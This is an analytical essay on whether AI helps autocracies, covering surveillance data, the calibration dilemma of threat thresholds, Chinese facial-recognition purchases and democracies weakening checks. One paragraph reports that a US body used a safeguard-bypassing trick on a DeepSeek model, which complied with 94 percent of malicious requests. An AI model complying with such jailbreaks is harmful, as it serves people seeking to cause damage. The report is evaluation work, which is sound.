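The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn an old weakness of autocracies into a strength. Twentieth-century dictators tried to collect all information in one place but could not process it. Machine learning works better with more data, so a government that can collect everything might know its people better than a democracy does.

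AI could also help a ruler detect false reports from officials. If a governor inflates a harvest or a general reports ammunition that does not exist, software can compare the claim with satellite images, payments and fuel use. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese system called Zero Trust searched government databases in 30 counties and cities for signs of corruption, and had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012. But several local governments had turned it off, which shows that officials can obstruct software as well as human inspectors.

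AI might also help the weak rulers in Egorov and Sonin's model, who avoid competent advisers for fear of betrayal, because an AI system could give competent advice without being a rival. However, Chinese developers must train their public chatbots to refuse some political questions, and a ruler's private adviser would have to be trained to answer them. The officials who supervised that training would have good reasons to make the system agree with them.

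Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) reject Harari's view in *Spirals of Delusion*. Farrell (2023) restates their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, arguing that officials distort any figure that affects their careers, and that a system trained on those figures will repeat the distortion. Autocracies also have few independent critics who can point out the mistake.

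Suppose two districts have the same amount of dissent, but last year the police recorded 60 cases in one and 40 in the other because they had more officers in the first. If software assigns officers according to recorded cases, the first district again gets 60 percent of the officers, who again find 60 percent of the cases. The ruler now has two years of data showing a difference in dissent that does not exist. American police forces have had similar problems with software that predicts crime, but journalists and researchers could investigate the problems and publish their findings.

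The best evidence for this side comes from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Farrell describes how Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Because people censor themselves, the model has few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes Yang's finding that the model became less accurate with more censorship and repression. It lost the most accuracy in crises, when people speak more openly and a government most needs to know what they are saying.

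Adding more censored posts barely improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved it significantly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also expects authoritarian governments to turn to foreign platforms for the data that their censorship has destroyed. Free countries may therefore be supplying autocracies with some of the information they lack.

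Newer language models have probably reduced this handicap in censorship, because their developers train them on text from much of the world. According to *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, China already uses such models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. The handicap in war planning is harder to fix, because a ruler can't learn from foreign websites which generals privately expect an invasion to fail.

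### The calibration dilemma

When real threats are rare, even an accurate surveillance system forces an autocrat to choose between missing opponents and flagging innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The system scores how dangerous each person is likely to be, and the regime must decide how high a score counts as a threat. A lower threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the regime.

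Suppose a city has a million inhabitants, 100 of whom are planning to overthrow the government. At the low threshold, the system flags 90 percent of the plotters and 1 percent of everyone else. At the high threshold, it flags 60 percent of the plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
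| Low threshold | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High threshold | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Low threshold, then a second, independent check | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |

At the low threshold, a system that classifies 99 percent of people correctly still produces 111 false alarms for each plotter it finds. The high threshold cuts false alarms by 90 percent but misses four times as many plotters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more data or better engineering will not remove the dilemma. They are right in that any threshold leaves some errors, but the last row of the table shows how much a good second check can reduce them. The second check in the example is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, whereas real checks often share blind spots. A careful plotter who leaves the phone at home, for instance, may escape both. Citizens also adapt by wearing masks or using coded language, and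 local officials manipulate the numbers that Beijing uses to judge them.

The dilemma also matters less to a ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people. According to a leaked Chinese police bulletin from June 2017, a surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and jailed another 706. Most people in these camps were Uyghurs, a Muslim minority with little power to hold the government accountable for its mistakes.

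Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between strict and loose settings, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's sudden retreat from its "zero covid" policy in December 2022, after three years of lockdowns and protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper. The retreat shows a government changing course when repression became too damaging, but it is weaker evidence about AI because economic strain and a highly contagious variant also pushed the government to end the policy.

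Democracies face the same arithmetic when they use these systems. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* describes how a facial-recognition error put Angela Lipps, an American, in jail for more than five months. It also says that American agencies and their suppliers often set the thresholds without telling the public. Courts and reporters can correct such errors only once they learn of them.

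### Unrest, surveillance and innovation in China

A study of Chinese facial recognition suggests that AI can strengthen an autocracy despite these problems, and that repression can in turn help the AI industry. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

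They first asked whether unrest led local police and other security agencies to buy more AI. Comparing each area with itself over time, they found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both, so they also used weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct effect on orders for police software. Purchases also rose after unrest that they could predict from local weather and from unrest elsewhere in China that day.

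Beraja and colleagues also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing areas could make AI look as if it caused unrest. The study therefore measured how strongly unrest responded to weather that favored it. This effect was about a quarter smaller in areas where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI that other agencies had bought, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

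Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks. This is some of the first direct evidence that a government can replace part of its security force with software.

Finally, the companies benefited. Within two years of its first security contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The contracts also tripled a company's chance of starting to export. Police data may have helped, because a company can use what it learns from millions of faces in other products. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

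These results form a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases suppress unrest, and the money and data help companies develop better tools. The evidence is weakest for the claim that purchases suppress unrest. That effect falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance in the basic test, though it meets the standard when the model accounts for population. The count of software products also includes many small improvements. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

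The study and Yang's experiment are compatible because people who are afraid can hide their opinions more easily than they can change their faces. AI may therefore help an autocracy find protesters long before it can help the ruler learn why they are angry.

### Whether outside scrutiny helps in AI

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that AI favors autocracies because nobody oversees how they use it. Oversight might even be an advantage if it reveals faults that developers would otherwise miss or hide.

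Some direct evidence supports outside testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek using a common trick for bypassing safeguards. According to Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, the model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety tests.

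This shows a difference in safety, but not that outside testing caused it. Most testing in the United States has been voluntary, so American companies may have been protecting their reputations. Amodei wants the law to require independent tests of the most powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to let the government block models that fail. If such a law passed, researchers could compare models released before and after it. Companies in autocracies can also be open. DeepSeek let anyone download its model, so foreigners could easily test it, and Chinese developers can read the results.

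The best evidence on public reporting of failures comes from other industries. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown, and the Soviet authorities did not share the lessons with operators at other plants. Eleven years later a reactor of the same type exploded at Chernobyl. Warnings can also be lost without secrecy. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, where the same fault led to a partial meltdown in 1979. After a public investigation, American power companies set up an institute to share such information. Several states now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but it is too early to know whether this makes their models more reliable.

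The evidence on trust is mixed. Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in 2018, and Britain ordered Huawei's removal from its own in 2020, partly because of American pressure. Australia's government worried about suppliers that might have to follow a foreign government's orders, and China has no independent courts that could block such orders. Many other countries kept buying from Huawei, and Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. China's lack of checks may not matter to customers who want cheap equipment or want to watch their own citizens.

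American suppliers can lose trust as well. After the 18-day shutdown of two leading models in June 2026, foreign customers knew they could lose access without warning. They might value a law that limited sudden shutdowns, much as lenders valued limits on the English Crown. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would share chips and AI defenses among its members and require them to reject AI-powered repression. Such a promise is more believable if courts or legislators can enforce it against the government that made it.

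### Dropping checks in order to win

Each side in a rivalry may give up safeguards because it fears the other will. Anthropic warns that governments in a close race could be reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to push people out of military and administrative decisions. A democracy that won the rivalry this way could lose much of what its citizens had wanted to protect.

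Some tools for this are already in use or under development. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, mentions software that would help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement identify people to deport. The Decoder reports that the agency also uses software from Palantir, through which the military accesses Anthropic's models.

According to The Decoder, Amodei would let democracies use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and propaganda always illegitimate, but would allow similar methods against autocracies abroad. This distinction may be difficult to maintain, because a system built to analyze foreigners' messages can usually analyze citizens' messages too.

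Some checks on government would weaken a country militarily more than others. A country would not be weaker against China if it banned the use of autonomous weapons against its own people, which Amodei supports, or stopped police from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Amodei also proposes that courts or a legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons. That could weaken a country in war, since an enemy might find a way to use the switch. A government could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, though it would then take longer to stop an illegal attack.

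Democracies have suspended checks before and restored them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them after the war. In 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his to a policeman, and the judges in his case criticized the police for still demanding the cards. The government abolished them in 1952. But restoration is never certain. If a country has an 80 percent chance of restoring a check after each crisis, it has only a 33 percent chance of still having that check after five.

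Willcock's protest succeeded because judges were willing to criticize the government and ministers had to care what voters thought. Amodei's proposals would be easiest to pass while both are still true of the United States, and much harder once a president could rely on automated police and on revenue from a few AI companies.
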